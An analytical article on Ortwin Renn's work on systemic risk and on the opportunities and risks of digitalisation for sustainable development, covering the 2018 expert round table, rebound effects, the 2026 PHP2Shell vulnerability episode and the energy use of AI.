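# Ortwin Renn on digitalisation and sustainable development: opportunities and systemic risks

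## Renn, systemic risk and the start of his work on digital technology

Digitalisation is the spread of digital data, networks and automated processing through the economy and everyday life. Sustainable development meets present needs without depriving later generations. In a 2021 article in the journal GAIA, Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, and two colleagues argued that digitalisation can serve sustainable development, but only if societies judge its benefits and risks together and everyone involved helps make its rules. The article draws on two parts of Renn's earlier work, a theory of what he calls systemic risk and a list of the side effects of digital technology that he helped draw up at a meeting of European scientists in 2018.

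Renn studied economics, sociology and social psychology and took his doctorate at the University of Cologne. Until he retired, he was professor of environment and technology assessment at the University of Stuttgart. From February 2016 to the end of 2022 he was also scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies (IASS) in Potsdam, which became the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in 2023. His projects there, according to RIFS's *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Ortwin Renn*, dealt with the energy transition, systemic risks and the effect of digitalisation on sustainable development. He and two colleagues direct Dialogik, a non-profit institute that studies and runs public participation processes. He therefore has both experience of such processes and a stake in them when he recommends that affected groups help write the rules. According to idw, a German science news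 service, his 2021 co-authors each led a research group at the IASS, Grischa Beier on digitalisation and sustainability and Pia-Johanna Schweizer on systemic risks.

Researchers usually judge sustainable development on three dimensions: ecological (emissions, energy, materials and the state of nature), economic (income and production) and social (such as work, fairness and political participation). RIFS's *Digitalisation creates opportunities and risks for sustainability* (2020), a report on a paper that Renn presented at the Digital Summit of Germany's economics ministry, uses the same three categories. A technology can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, software that shortens delivery routes saves fuel but may leave drivers with less say over their working day.

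Path dependency and the rebound effect also come up throughout the debate. Path dependency means that early choices make later changes of course costly or impossible. For example, a factory that has built its whole production around one supplier's data format will pay heavily to leave that supplier. The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that is lost because greater efficiency leads to more production or use.

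### Systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" became familiar during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when failures spread from bank to bank. In *The Systemic Risk Perspective*, Renn (2022) extends it to any system that a society cannot do without, such as the supply of energy, water and food, health care, education or internet access. He defines a risk as systemic if it could stop such a system from functioning, or damage it so badly that it could not recover, or not quickly. Deaths and illness still count, but the main concern is whether the service continues.

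He then gives four characteristics. The first is complexity, by which he means that many factors lie between a trigger and its consequences and strengthen or weaken one another, so nobody can draw a reliable chain from cause to effect. Experts can often reconstruct what happened afterwards, but they cannot predict it.

This leads to an unusual kind of uncertainty, which goes beyond the margin of error in any statistical estimate. Renn says the same cause can have different effects in two situations, even when an observer knows exactly how the situations differ. He compares this with cancer, where doctors may know how many people in a population will fall ill but not which ones. With systemic risks, even the number for the population is often uncertain, especially when circumstances are changing.

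Systemic risks also cross borders between countries and between sectors. Renn's example is variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the human illness linked to mad cow disease. He counts only about 174 additional cases in Europe, among some 300 million exposed people. Yet ministers resigned, British farming lost a great deal of money, and governments rebuilt food safety agencies in Britain, in Germany and at the European level. The effects spread from health to the economy, then to politics, and then to institutions, and the perceived risk grew at each step.

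The last characteristic, and for Renn probably the most troublesome, is the tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and perhaps permanently.

Car accidents, by contrast, are a conventional risk. The causes are known and close to the harm, the damage stays within one sector, and a government can act on each step between cause and harm with safer cars and better-trained drivers. Fatal car accidents in Germany fell from close to 22,000 in 1972 to 3,059 in 2019. People now drive about 2.6 times as far, so the risk per kilometre has fallen by more than 90%.

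That success came largely from trial and error. Each crash is small enough for the road system to survive, and crashes are frequent enough for engineers and lawmakers to learn from them. This way of learning fails where there are tipping points, because the results look good right up to the threshold. Renn argues that before 2008, people in finance knew they should not inflate assets with no real value behind them, but they kept making money and each expected to get out before the collapse. When the losses came, it was too late to correct course, and governments had to rescue the banks with taxpayers' money. Renn concludes that societies must change course before the negative feedback arrives.

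This rule is demanding, because if nobody can locate the threshold in advance, nobody can easily show that a given precaution was necessary, and a society might spend heavily on avoiding thresholds that don't exist. Renn proposes replacing experience with simulation, so that people can watch a model of the system go wrong, and letting the public and interest groups deliberate on what to do. The proposal is hard to reconcile with his own account of complexity, since the models would have to represent systems that he describes as beyond prediction. They could still be useful for showing what kind of failure is possible, but not when it will happen.

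Renn also argues that, for psychological reasons, most systemic risks get less attention than they deserve. People look for causes near an event in time and space, so the idea that exhaust from a car in Germany contributes to a flood in Bangladesh sounds far-fetched to them. Meanwhile, about 78% of Germans think life has become riskier over the past two decades, although accidents have declined and life expectancy has risen. The evidence that most systemic risks get too little attention is mixed. Renn himself uses mad cow disease as an example of a systemic risk, but the public reaction to it was far out of proportion to the number of victims. The public also knows about climate change, his main example of neglect. Renn accepts this but says people don't take it seriously enough, and he points to renewable energy, whose share of the world's energy supply he puts at 7% in 1998 and 11% some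 twenty years later. But such slow progress could equally reflect the cost of replacing power stations and vehicles, or disputes between states over who should pay.

The list of characteristics has changed somewhat over the years. The Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies' *Neue Lösungen für den Umgang mit systemischen Risiken* (2020), a press release on a journal issue that Renn and Schweizer edited, lists complexity, uncertainty, cross-border effects and "ambiguity", meaning that people can reasonably interpret the same risk differently. Renn (2025), in *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?*, a set of lecture slides, lists both tipping points and the potential for conflicting interpretations, along with cascades from one sector into another. The examples have also changed. The 2020 press release includes cybersecurity alongside climate change and pandemics, whereas the overview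 in the 2025 slides ranges from climate and biodiversity to corruption, political polarisation and threats to cultural identity, with no entry for digital technology. A category that includes both a collapsing bank and corruption is very broad, and it is not obvious that everything in it has a tipping point.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

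### The 2018 expert round table

Renn joined the 2018 meeting through a series of round tables that Roland Scholz, Peter Parycek and Gerald Steiner launched from Austria. Danube University Krems, where the three worked, took the view that research money had gone mostly into developing technology, while social scientists had studied only certain aspects, such as privacy and job losses. The series began in Japan in 2017. Sugiyama, Deguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Unintended Side Effects of Digital Transition*, describe the questions put to that meeting: which side effects most need attention, how disciplines could work together on them, and which partners in business, government and civil society would want to join.

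The German research ministry funded the European meeting that followed. Scholz, Bartelsman and colleagues (2018) report in *Unintended side effects of the digital transition* that 17 experts supplied 42 propositions from ten perspectives and then discussed them for a full day. The perspectives included industry, economics, psychology, genetics, cyberwarfare and ethics. Each proposition was a short thesis about an unintended side effect, which the organisers called an "unseen", or about how to deal with such effects.

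Renn wrote on sustainable development together with Armin Grunwald, of the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe. They put forward four propositions, and the appendices of *Unintended Side Effects of the Digital Transition* give an intended change and a side effect for three of them:

1. "Digital efficiency rebounds". Digital monitoring and control should make technologies more efficient, so that they need less energy and material. The side effect is that the use of both goes up, because costs fall and the economy grows.
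2. "Digital threats related to democracy". Intelligent software on the web should inform citizens better and help them to take part in politics. The side effects are political manipulation, selective and opinionated information that suits each person's bias, a loss of privacy, and surveillance everywhere.
3. "Loss of and redefining labor". Digital services should do away with boring routine work and change the demand for labour. The side effect is a reduction of working time in many fields.
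4. "Transdisciplinary, transformative and transition management". Transdisciplinary here means that scientists and practitioners define a problem and work out answers together. Transition management is the steering of long-term change in a whole sector, such as energy supply. This proposition has no row in the table of side effects, presumably because it describes a way of working and not a harm.

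In the propositions on efficiency and democracy, the same process produces both the benefit and the harm. Renn, Beier and Schweizer made this idea central to their article three years later. The proposition on work is more ambiguous, because shorter working time is a loss for someone paid by the hour and a gain for someone whose income stays the same. The outcome therefore depends on how a society shares the work and the proceeds.

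The side effects also don't all fit Renn's definition of systemic risk equally well. Manipulation of an election could suddenly damage a system on which a society depends. A rebound in energy use crosses sectors and is easy to overlook, since cheaper products please both the maker and the buyer. But it may grow gradually, with no threshold of its own, and become dangerous only by adding to a problem such as climate change that does have tipping points. In the table of side effects, the words "systemic risks" appear beside a proposition by Parycek and Gabriela Viale Pereira on faults in the operation and maintenance of networked systems, but beside none of Grunwald and Renn's.

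Other participants had reached similar conclusions. Mattias Höjer and Lorenz Hilty, who wrote on environmental systems, also expected cheaper products to raise the use of energy and materials, unless production dematerialises, meaning that goods and services are provided with less material. Grunwald and Renn's entry does not include this condition. Dirk Helbing and Stefan Klauser shared Grunwald and Renn's concern about democracy and attributed part of the problem to private ownership of the web. Contributors on industry and economics also expected work to be redefined.

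An expert round table is useful for finding shared concerns of this sort across distant fields and for turning vague worries into testable claims. Höjer and Hilty's condition is a good example, because researchers can measure whether production has dematerialised. The experts contributed judgements rather than measurements, so their day of discussion could not establish how large a rebound is, how many jobs will be lost, or whether software changed voters' opinions. They may also have agreed simply because they had read the same literature.

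The way the paper was produced is another reason for caution. Fifteen of the 17 people who wrote propositions are also among its 18 authors, so largely the same people supplied the material and analysed it. The organisers had asked for both positive and negative side effects, but most entries in the table describe problems.

The choice of participants matters at least as much. The 2018 paper includes a table of thirteen side effects from the Japanese meeting, among them dependence on dominant platforms, underemployment because of AI, and internet addiction. None concerns the use of energy or materials, probably because nobody at that meeting had come to speak about the environment, rather than because rebound effects matter less in Japan. Pereira, Estevez and colleagues report in *South American Expert Roundtable* on a later, larger meeting in South America, with 20 experts, 39 propositions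 and two days of discussion. More people and more time may make a list fuller, but it still includes only what the participants thought important.

In Europe, the environment came up but was not the leading topic. When participants pinned up the topics they wanted to pursue, data and its ownership drew four entries, ethics and human autonomy also drew four, and the topic that included energy and climate drew two. Scholz and colleagues therefore recommended transdisciplinary processes on the ownership, economic value, use and accessibility of data, and on decision-making by algorithms, to produce guidelines for responsible use. The German project DiDaT later took up that task.

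## The 2021 argument: opportunities and risks with the same cause

In *The opportunities and risks of digitalisation for sustainable development*, Renn, Beier and Schweizer (2021) argue that societies should judge the benefits and risks of digitalisation together because many of the opportunities come with closely related risks. They also argue that everyone involved should help design the rules, a process they call co-design, because digitalisation is complex and uncertain.

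Complexity alone does not justify co-design, since it could equally be a reason to leave the rules to specialists. Renn and Schweizer's work on systemic risk offers a further reason for co-design. In the 2020 press release from the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies, they and their co-authors hold that risk management in a democracy must both reduce risks and have democratic legitimacy. Schweizer adds that any assessment has to allow for how people will react. On this view, affected groups belong in the process partly because they have a right to a say and partly because experts are trying to predict their behaviour.

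Two other texts go into more detail. The first is the 2020 Digital Summit paper by the same three researchers, which RIFS summarised. The second is an article on international development by Renn, Beier and Matthess, which the Catalan magazine IDEES published in May 2022 in *Risks and opportunities of the digital transformation*. The article sets about three goals for each dimension.

### The three dimensions

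The ecological goals are decarbonisation (lower carbon emissions), dematerialisation and renaturalisation (giving land back to nature). The main promise is that information can replace energy and materials. For example, a video call can replace a flight. But the 2020 paper counts the information and communications sector among the major emitters of carbon dioxide. In IDEES, Renn and colleagues write that more devices, streaming and cloud services cancel out many of the savings from avoided travel. They expect the problem to be worse in developing countries, where a digital business may add to the economy without replacing something that used more energy.

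In 2020 the authors called on companies to adopt clear environmental goals, such as running servers and other devices only on renewable electricity. This would lower emissions without anyone giving up video calls. But it would do nothing about the materials in the devices, and if the supply of renewable electricity doesn't grow, other users will have less of it.

The economic goals are a circular economy, long-term jobs with social protection, and an economy that stays open, innovative and competitive. In a circular economy, one industry's waste becomes another's raw material, so a recycler needs to know what a product contains, where it is and who could use the parts. The IDEES article therefore calls for digital product identification and for compatible data standards that cover a product's whole life. Beier calls digitalisation "absolutely vital" to a circular economy, and the 2020 paper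 suggests using artificial intelligence for the logistics. But the digital sector also sells smartphones that people soon replace and can't easily repair or recycle.

Renn and colleagues cite research that identifies such data standards as a new obstacle for small firms from developing countries that want to join international supply chains. A standard that helps recyclers could therefore make the economy less open, and two of the three economic goals would then conflict.

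Digitalisation also creates new industries with well-paid work while replacing jobs elsewhere, and Schweizer asks for solutions that keep unemployment low and help the people who lose out. The gains and losses may fall in different countries, because networked production tends to demand more skills and places that pay low wages may struggle to attract qualified staff.

The social goals are fair living conditions within and between generations, sovereignty and active participation, and what the IDEES article calls "social and cultural identification" with the changes and their pace. The evidence it cites on fairness is mixed. A study from Mexico suggests that internet access reduces poverty, especially in the countryside, but a review of research found that internet investment benefits advanced economies more and that its benefits for the poor elsewhere remain uncertain. Mobile phones can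 help women to run businesses without necessarily changing their status in the community. Cultural identification is difficult because many digital technologies come with a lifestyle that seems alien in many countries.

The 2020 paper's example for the social dimension is online anonymity. People who can hide their names can speak without fear of reprisals, and for the same reason they can insult and threaten others.

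Anonymity is the clearest case of an opportunity and a risk with the same cause, and the only one that RIFS's summary describes in those terms. Any rule that unmasks an abuser also makes it easier to unmask a dissident. Recycling software and short-lived phones both come from the digital sector, but they are connected much more loosely, since a government could require phones with replaceable batteries without losing any of the recycling software. Avoided travel and digital emissions fall in between, because a video call needs servers and a network, but most of what people stream never replaced a journey. Where a benefit and a harm can be separated, a society can reduce the harm without giving up the benefit, and it has to weigh one against the other only where they can't.

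### Path dependency and the recommendations

*The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development* (2021), the Research Institute for Sustainability's press release on the 2021 article, says that the flexibility of digital services creates important opportunities for sustainability but can also lead to path dependencies that are hard to reverse unless discovered early.

A flexible system can become hard to change because its flexibility is greatest at the beginning. Suppose a group of hospitals commissions a system for patient records. At first it can choose any format, any supplier and any rule about who sees what. Ten years later it has millions of records in that format, staff who are used to the system, and laboratories and insurers whose own software depends on it. The code may still be as easy to edit, but the records, work habits and outside software that have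 built up around it are hard to change.

The authors therefore want early assessment. But when a service is new, there is little evidence of what it will do, and by the time there is enough, changing it has become expensive. Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. It is a particular problem for Renn because he holds that experts can often explain complex systems only in hindsight. Early assessment could still help identify which decisions will be hard to undo, as that is easier to foresee than their effects. For example, the hospitals can insist on a format that another supplier could read, even though they can't know how they will want to use their records in ten years.

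According to the Research Institute for Sustainability, the authors do not expect digital innovations to deliver the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals as a matter of course. They recommend:

- technology assessment that draws on several disciplines and follows the links between environmental, economic and social effects
- access to digital media for all parts of society, the skills to use them, and fast, reliable internet throughout the country, including rural areas
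- targeted support for small and medium-sized firms as they modernise
- products and production processes that need less energy and material
- clear rules on data security and data sovereignty (control over one's own data)
- a participatory process in which the parties involved design objectives, rules and regulations together, with the UN goals as their guide.

Schweizer puts the rules on data "above all" the rest. She argues that people will stop accepting digital innovations if nobody deals with security and sovereignty, and that this could endanger the whole effort. She may overestimate how readily people give up a convenient service they distrust.

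Some of the recommendations also conflict with each other. Fast internet in every village is good for inclusion, but it will probably mean more devices and more streaming, which the same researchers list as ecological risks. The UN goals can't be used to settle such conflicts, because they include both economic growth and responsible consumption without a ranking. The people in the co-design process would have to do the ranking, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

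### Which of these risks are systemic?

The word "systemic" has different meanings in the titles of the 2020 paper and the 2021 article. The German title of the 2020 paper translates as "Systemic opportunities and risks of digitalisation", so there the word describes the risks. The subtitle of the 2021 article is "a systemic perspective", which means a way of looking at many connected effects at once and can also cover ordinary risks.

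The difference affects how early a society has to act. Renn's rule that societies must change course before the bad news arrives assumes that there are tipping points. Where there are none, trial and error works, as it did for road safety. This section therefore applies his definition to each risk in turn, but the verdicts are not Renn's own.

Short-lived devices are an ordinary problem rather than a systemic one. The causes are well known, the waste grows with each discarded device, and a government can tighten repair rules at any time. The sector's carbon emissions are similar, except that they add to climate change, which is systemic. That makes cutting them urgent, but carbon dioxide from a data centre is no more systemic than the same amount from a cement works.

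Job losses cross sectors and borders, and they can be severe for the people affected. But they are mostly a problem of distribution, which governments can respond to as it develops. They would become systemic if they came so fast that unemployment insurance or public finances broke down, but the 2020 summary doesn't cover their speed.

The digital divide is harder to classify as either a lasting injustice or a threat of breakdown. People who have never been online have no internet service to lose, but they do lose services they used to have when banks and public offices close their counters because most customers have moved online. This path dependency can shut people out of a vital service that is still running well. Renn's definition depends on whether the system still functions, so it could easily leave out this kind of exclusion.

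Abuse from anonymous accounts is a borderline case of systemic risk. A single threat has a victim and a culprit, and the police can deal with it. But the problem is arguably systemic because a democracy needs public debate, and abuse could drive out so many people that the debate stops working. The causes would certainly be complex, and the effects would spread from the internet into politics. It is unclear, though, whether there is a tipping point or just a gradual decline.

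Failures of data security fit the concept of systemic risk best. In *Systemic Risks*, Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018) describe risks that spread by contagion, often through a network, so that a seemingly harmless local event can bring down a whole system. Connected computers that run the same software face almost exactly this kind of risk.

The IDEES article also includes figures that point to a possible systemic risk, though it uses them to show how unevenly the digital economy is spread. It reports that the big IT brands outsource 80% of their manufacturing to only five suppliers, and that ten economies accounted for more than 90% of the value added in making information and communications technology in 2017. With production this concentrated, trouble at a few companies could leave hospitals, power companies and banks around the world short of equipment.

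One of the listed risks clearly meets the definition, and a few others might under certain conditions. The rest are trade-offs or ordinary problems. They still deserve attention, and it may still be wise to look at them together, but the argument for acting before there is evidence of harm is much weaker for them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent software scare is an example of systemic risk. Some 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. The flaws had been in the software for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 security researchers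 at Calif used AI to help build working attacks.

*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide after the announcement. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attacks, and the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said it had expected attackers to move much faster.

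SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no known mass exploitation as of the afternoon of 26 October. Attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher at Perplexity, an AI company, had deliberately set up to favour the attackers. Trail of Bits, a security firm, had an unreleased attack that its chief executive said worked on standard configurations. Later accounts differ. On 4 November, in the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, Ferreira (2026) wrote of an exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking whether the alarm had been an emergency or an overreaction.

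The case has most of the features on Renn's list. The software supports vital services in many countries and sectors. Experts underestimated the danger when they left the bugs alone in 2024, then overestimated it when they expected a rapid wave of break-ins. There was also something like a tipping point, because websites ran without trouble for years until someone worked out how to exploit the flaws. But the system didn't collapse, at least not in the first days, when the clearest disruption came from precautions. The response to mad cow disease also did more damage than the disease itself.

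The case is also awkward for the paper's recommendations. People found the bugs early, in 2024, but judged them by what attackers could do at the time. Such assessments go out of date as tools improve, so someone has to keep repeating them. Broad participation is also risky here. Consulting every affected website about the flaws would have alerted attackers as well, and Constantin reports that, according to Amazon, attackers were already probing four days before the announcement. Participants in a co-design process could agree in advance on who should hear about a flaw and when, or on who pays to maintain software that everyone uses, but they could hardly handle the flaw itself in public.

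## Does digital efficiency reduce the use of energy and materials?

Grunwald and Renn predicted in 2018 that digital efficiency would eventually raise the use of energy and materials. There are three broad positions on whether they were right. Optimists expect digital tools, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to save much more than they consume. Renn and Beier think savings are possible, but only with the right incentives and rules. A Berlin group around Steffen Lange and Tilman Santarius thinks societies must also limit how much they consume, because efficiency alone mostly makes consumption cheaper.

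### Measuring a rebound

A simple formula gives the size of a rebound:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If new software cuts the energy that a factory needs per unit by 30%, the factory uses 30% less energy for the same output. But each unit also costs less to make, so suppose the factory lowers its price and sells 20% more. Its energy use is then 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times the old level, a saving of 16% instead of 30%. The rebound, the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 1 − 16/30, or about 47%. If output grew by about 43%, energy use would return to its old level, a rebound of 100%. Above that point, efficiency increases total energy use. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had led people to burn more coal.

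*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency must improve, and demand must be elastic, meaning that people buy more when the price falls. The rise in demand is often small when only energy is saved. If energy makes up a tenth of a product's cost, a 30% cut in energy use makes the product only 3% cheaper, which is rarely enough to raise sales by the 43% that would cancel the saving. But digital tools also save labour and time. A self-driving lorry could make freight much cheaper without using any less fuel per kilometre, and customers might then send far more goods by road.

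Two other things raise energy use without being a rebound. One is the energy the digital equipment itself needs. If the sensors and servers in the example used 5% of the factory's original energy, the saving would shrink from 16% to 11%, even though they hadn't led anyone to buy more.

Output can also grow for reasons unrelated to the software. If the factory's orders had risen by 20% anyway, energy use would still be 16% lower than the year before. Without the software it would have been 20% higher, so the software would have saved the full 30%, with no rebound. The electricity meter shows the same figure whether or not the software caused the growth. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know what the factory would have produced without the software, and very little of the evidence on digital technology includes that.

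### The optimistic case

The best figures for the optimists come from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 terawatt-hours, or TWh) by 2035, which is 3% of the world's final energy consumption. All the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects 950 TWh for 2030. The possible savings are almost four times the projected consumption, although the two figures are for different years and the savings are not only of electricity.

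AI is also rapidly becoming more efficient. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a 33-fold drop over one year in the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's Gemini.

Optimists can point to history too. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) recall the alarming forecasts people made about the energy use of computers during the dot-com boom. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet later showed that these had not come true, partly because the forecasters had overlooked how much more efficient data centres would become. Luccioni and colleagues accept this but don't think AI will necessarily follow the same path.

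The IEA's figure of 13 exajoules assumes that companies and governments overcome the barriers to using AI more widely. Energy companies in its survey named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier, and policies that promote AI cover less than half of the world's energy demand. So the most optimistic figure already assumes a good deal of government action, which is close to what Renn and Beier recommend.

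The IEA estimates that AI could also raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, because higher productivity would bring economic growth. This would cancel less than half of the 3% saving at the lower end of the range and all of it at the upper end. The IEA adds that energy policy and technology will matter much more than this extra growth.

Estimates of avoided emissions are harder to obtain than estimates of avoided energy, because they depend on which fuel people would have burned. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted navigation among Google Maps users, based on data gathered by Google, that found an average reduction in emissions of 3.4%. They contrast it with early research on automation in homes and workplaces, which found that automation increased overall resource use. Both results can be correct. A better route saves fuel on a given trip, but people may drive more when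 driving is easier, or spend the time they save on something that uses energy.

### The German factory studies

Renn and Beier's position is based largely on research into Industry 4.0, the German name for manufacturing in which machines, products and data systems are networked. Beier (2021), in *Making the Digital Transformation Deliver for Sustainability*, expects Industry 4.0 to make factories more efficient, but reports that in many cases this will not greatly reduce their total use of energy and materials.

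Renn relies on three studies by researchers at the IASS and their colleagues. Niehoff and Beier (2018) looked at what experts in Germany perceived and expected. Fritzsche, Niehoff and Beier (2018) examined the gap between science and policy on Industry 4.0 and climate change. Beier, Kiefer and Knopf (2020) used a case study of the German car industry to examine how companies could use big data in environmental management. These designs are good for finding out how companies and policymakers think about the subject, but much weaker for showing how a factory's energy use changed after it went digital, which would require measurements from many factories over several years.

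Beier gives three reasons why efficiency gains often fail to reduce total use:

- Production rises in absolute terms.
- Companies concentrate only on the efficiency of their processes.
- Companies don't use digital technology to its full potential in environmental management.

Only the first of these can be a rebound, and only if the efficiency gain caused the extra production. The second could mean that a company saves electricity on a machine but never considers whether its product could last longer or contain less metal. In the third, the company has data that could cut waste but doesn't use it, so there is no saving to lose. This favours Renn and Beier's position, since better management and suitable rules could fix the second and third problems without anyone having to produce less.

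The most encouraging example in Beier's article comes from outside the IASS. In one case from the car industry, Riazi and colleagues (2016) cut the energy use of industrial robots by up to 30% by changing their movements, which programmers usually optimise only for speed. This needed little if any new hardware, and a car maker is unlikely to sell many more cars because its robots use less electricity, so the rebound is probably small. But the saving applies only to the robots. If robots used a tenth of a factory's electricity, for example, the factory would save at most 3%.

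Digital technology can also cut emissions without reducing energy use. Beier suggests that factories could schedule production for times when wind and solar power are plentiful. But fitting sensors, processors and communication equipment to existing machines takes a lot of material and energy. Beier says research has yet to confirm that the savings can make up for this, and Renn and colleagues wrote a year later that only longer-term evaluation is likely to give a clearer answer.

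In *How sustainable is the digital world?*, an editorial for a special issue of GAIA, Renn (2023) again leaves the question open. He writes that Industry 4.0 allows factories to use less material and produce less waste, but that higher production and the operation of the devices can also increase consumption. He calls for "wise" regulation. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, is a little more specific and calls for rules designed to turn efficiency gains into net reductions in resource use.

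Neither of these specifies how strict the rules would have to be, though their effect depends heavily on it. A subsidy for efficient machines would lower the cost of production and might increase the rebound. An energy tax that rises as machines improve would keep the product's price from falling, so people would have less reason to buy more of it. A binding cap on energy use would stop the total from rising regardless of efficiency. But a cap limits consumption, so if Renn and Beier supported one, they would be recommending much the same thing as the third group.

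### Efficiency with limits

*Digital Reset* (Lange, Santarius, Dencik and colleagues, 2022) presents the results of a two-year dialogue between 15 experts, including Höjer and Hilty, who had also taken part in the 2018 round table. The group concludes that digitalisation in its current form is "optimising the unsustainable status quo rather than transforming it". It argues that digitalisation is only a means to sustainability, so governments should choose which technologies to support by whether they help to change whole sectors.

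In transport, for example, they would favour apps that combine trains, buses and bicycles over high-tech cars. In construction, better data on existing buildings could reduce the need for new ones. They want devices that people can repair, and policies to restrain digital marketing that encourages overconsumption. They also want to control and eventually replace the growth-oriented business models of the big technology companies, which the companies would obviously resist.

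Sufficiency means using less in absolute terms by rethinking needs or changing habits. The best argument for it is that the climate responds to total emissions, whereas efficiency only concerns the amount per unit. In the factory example, a 30% improvement in efficiency does not guarantee that the total falls. Combined with a limit on total use, however, efficiency lets people have more goods and services within that limit.

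This argument is probably most convincing for materials. Luccioni and colleagues cite a comparison in which making one Kindle e-reader caused as much carbon dioxide as 115 printed books, so the device saves emissions only if it replaces more than 115 printed books before its owner buys a newer model. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and only about 22% of electronic waste is formally collected and recycled. According to one estimate, AI will add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes by 2030, partly because companies replace chips that could last about five years with faster ones. More efficient chips don't solve this problem, and can make it worse by giving companies a reason to throw the old ones away.

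Researchers have paid much less attention to sufficiency than to efficiency. In *Digitalization and sustainability*, Santarius and Wagner (2023) studied all 215 papers from six conferences on information and communications technology (ICT) for sustainability, held between 2013 and 2019. They classified the papers by strategy, such as efficiency, sufficiency or consistency, and by the level at which the technology has its effect. Consistency here means using renewable energy and materials and closing material cycles, as in a circular economy.

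| Level of effect | Efficiency | Sufficiency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making, running and disposing of devices | 45 | 11 | 8 |
| What people do with the technology | 67 | 33 | 21 |
| Economic structures and institutions | 18 | 7 | 0 |

A paper can appear in more than one cell, and 27 papers fitted none of the strategies or levels. One researcher first sorted the papers from their abstracts and read the full text in most cases. A second researcher checked a random sample.

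Efficiency clearly dominates, but the table somewhat exaggerates the bias because Santarius and Wagner counted work on rebound effects under efficiency. Eight of the 18 papers in the bottom left cell deal with efficiency and related rebounds, so some of them may criticise efficiency as a strategy. One such paper found that mobile networks in Finland had become much more efficient, but their total energy use kept growing because people used more data. The counts also can't show which strategy works best. Researchers may write about efficiency because it is easier to study or because funders prefer it.

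Even researchers who are sceptical of growth still mention efficiency more often than rebound effects. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026), which reviews a workshop series on computing and ecological limits, finds that about 60% of the workshop papers mention efficiency, while only about 20% also discuss Jevons' paradox or rebound effects.

This leaves the third position with a good argument but little direct evidence. Santarius and Wagner mention a promising case in which energy suppliers offered tools for managing energy in apartment buildings. Residents began to discuss how warm their homes needed to be, and often turned the temperature down. They did this voluntarily, whereas a government that limited consumption by law would have to decide whose consumption to limit. That is especially difficult in countries where many people still lack basic goods. *Digital Reset* aims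 at "decent lives for all people within planetary boundaries", but people disagree about what a decent life includes.

### AI and electricity since 2025

AI is a natural test of these positions because its efficiency and energy use are both changing fast. The IEA puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 TWh, about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 TWh given in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres' use grew by 17% that year, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

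If the energy per task fell by 90% and total energy use rose by 50%, the formula would give a misleading rebound of about 156%. To use that much energy on the old kinds of task, AI data centres would have had to handle about fifteen times as many of them, but the IEA reports that the big providers had only about three times as many active users. Much of the difference presumably comes from new kinds of task, such as generating a video or letting an AI agent work on a problem, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. People use these services mainly because AI can now do things it couldn't do before, so at least part of the growth isn't due to efficiency.

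Luccioni and colleagues report that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although the chips had become more efficient. They describe this as a direct rebound. Lower cost per calculation surely helped sales, but here too the figures can't show how many chips Nvidia would have sold without it.

Efficiency may also save very little at the moment because the IEA describes shortages of grid connections and advanced chips, and a company that can't get more electricity will probably use any efficiency gain to run more AI on the electricity it has. The forecasts fit this view. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, and the 2026 forecast is almost the same despite the rapid efficiency gains in between. But the IEA may have already included those gains in its earlier forecast.

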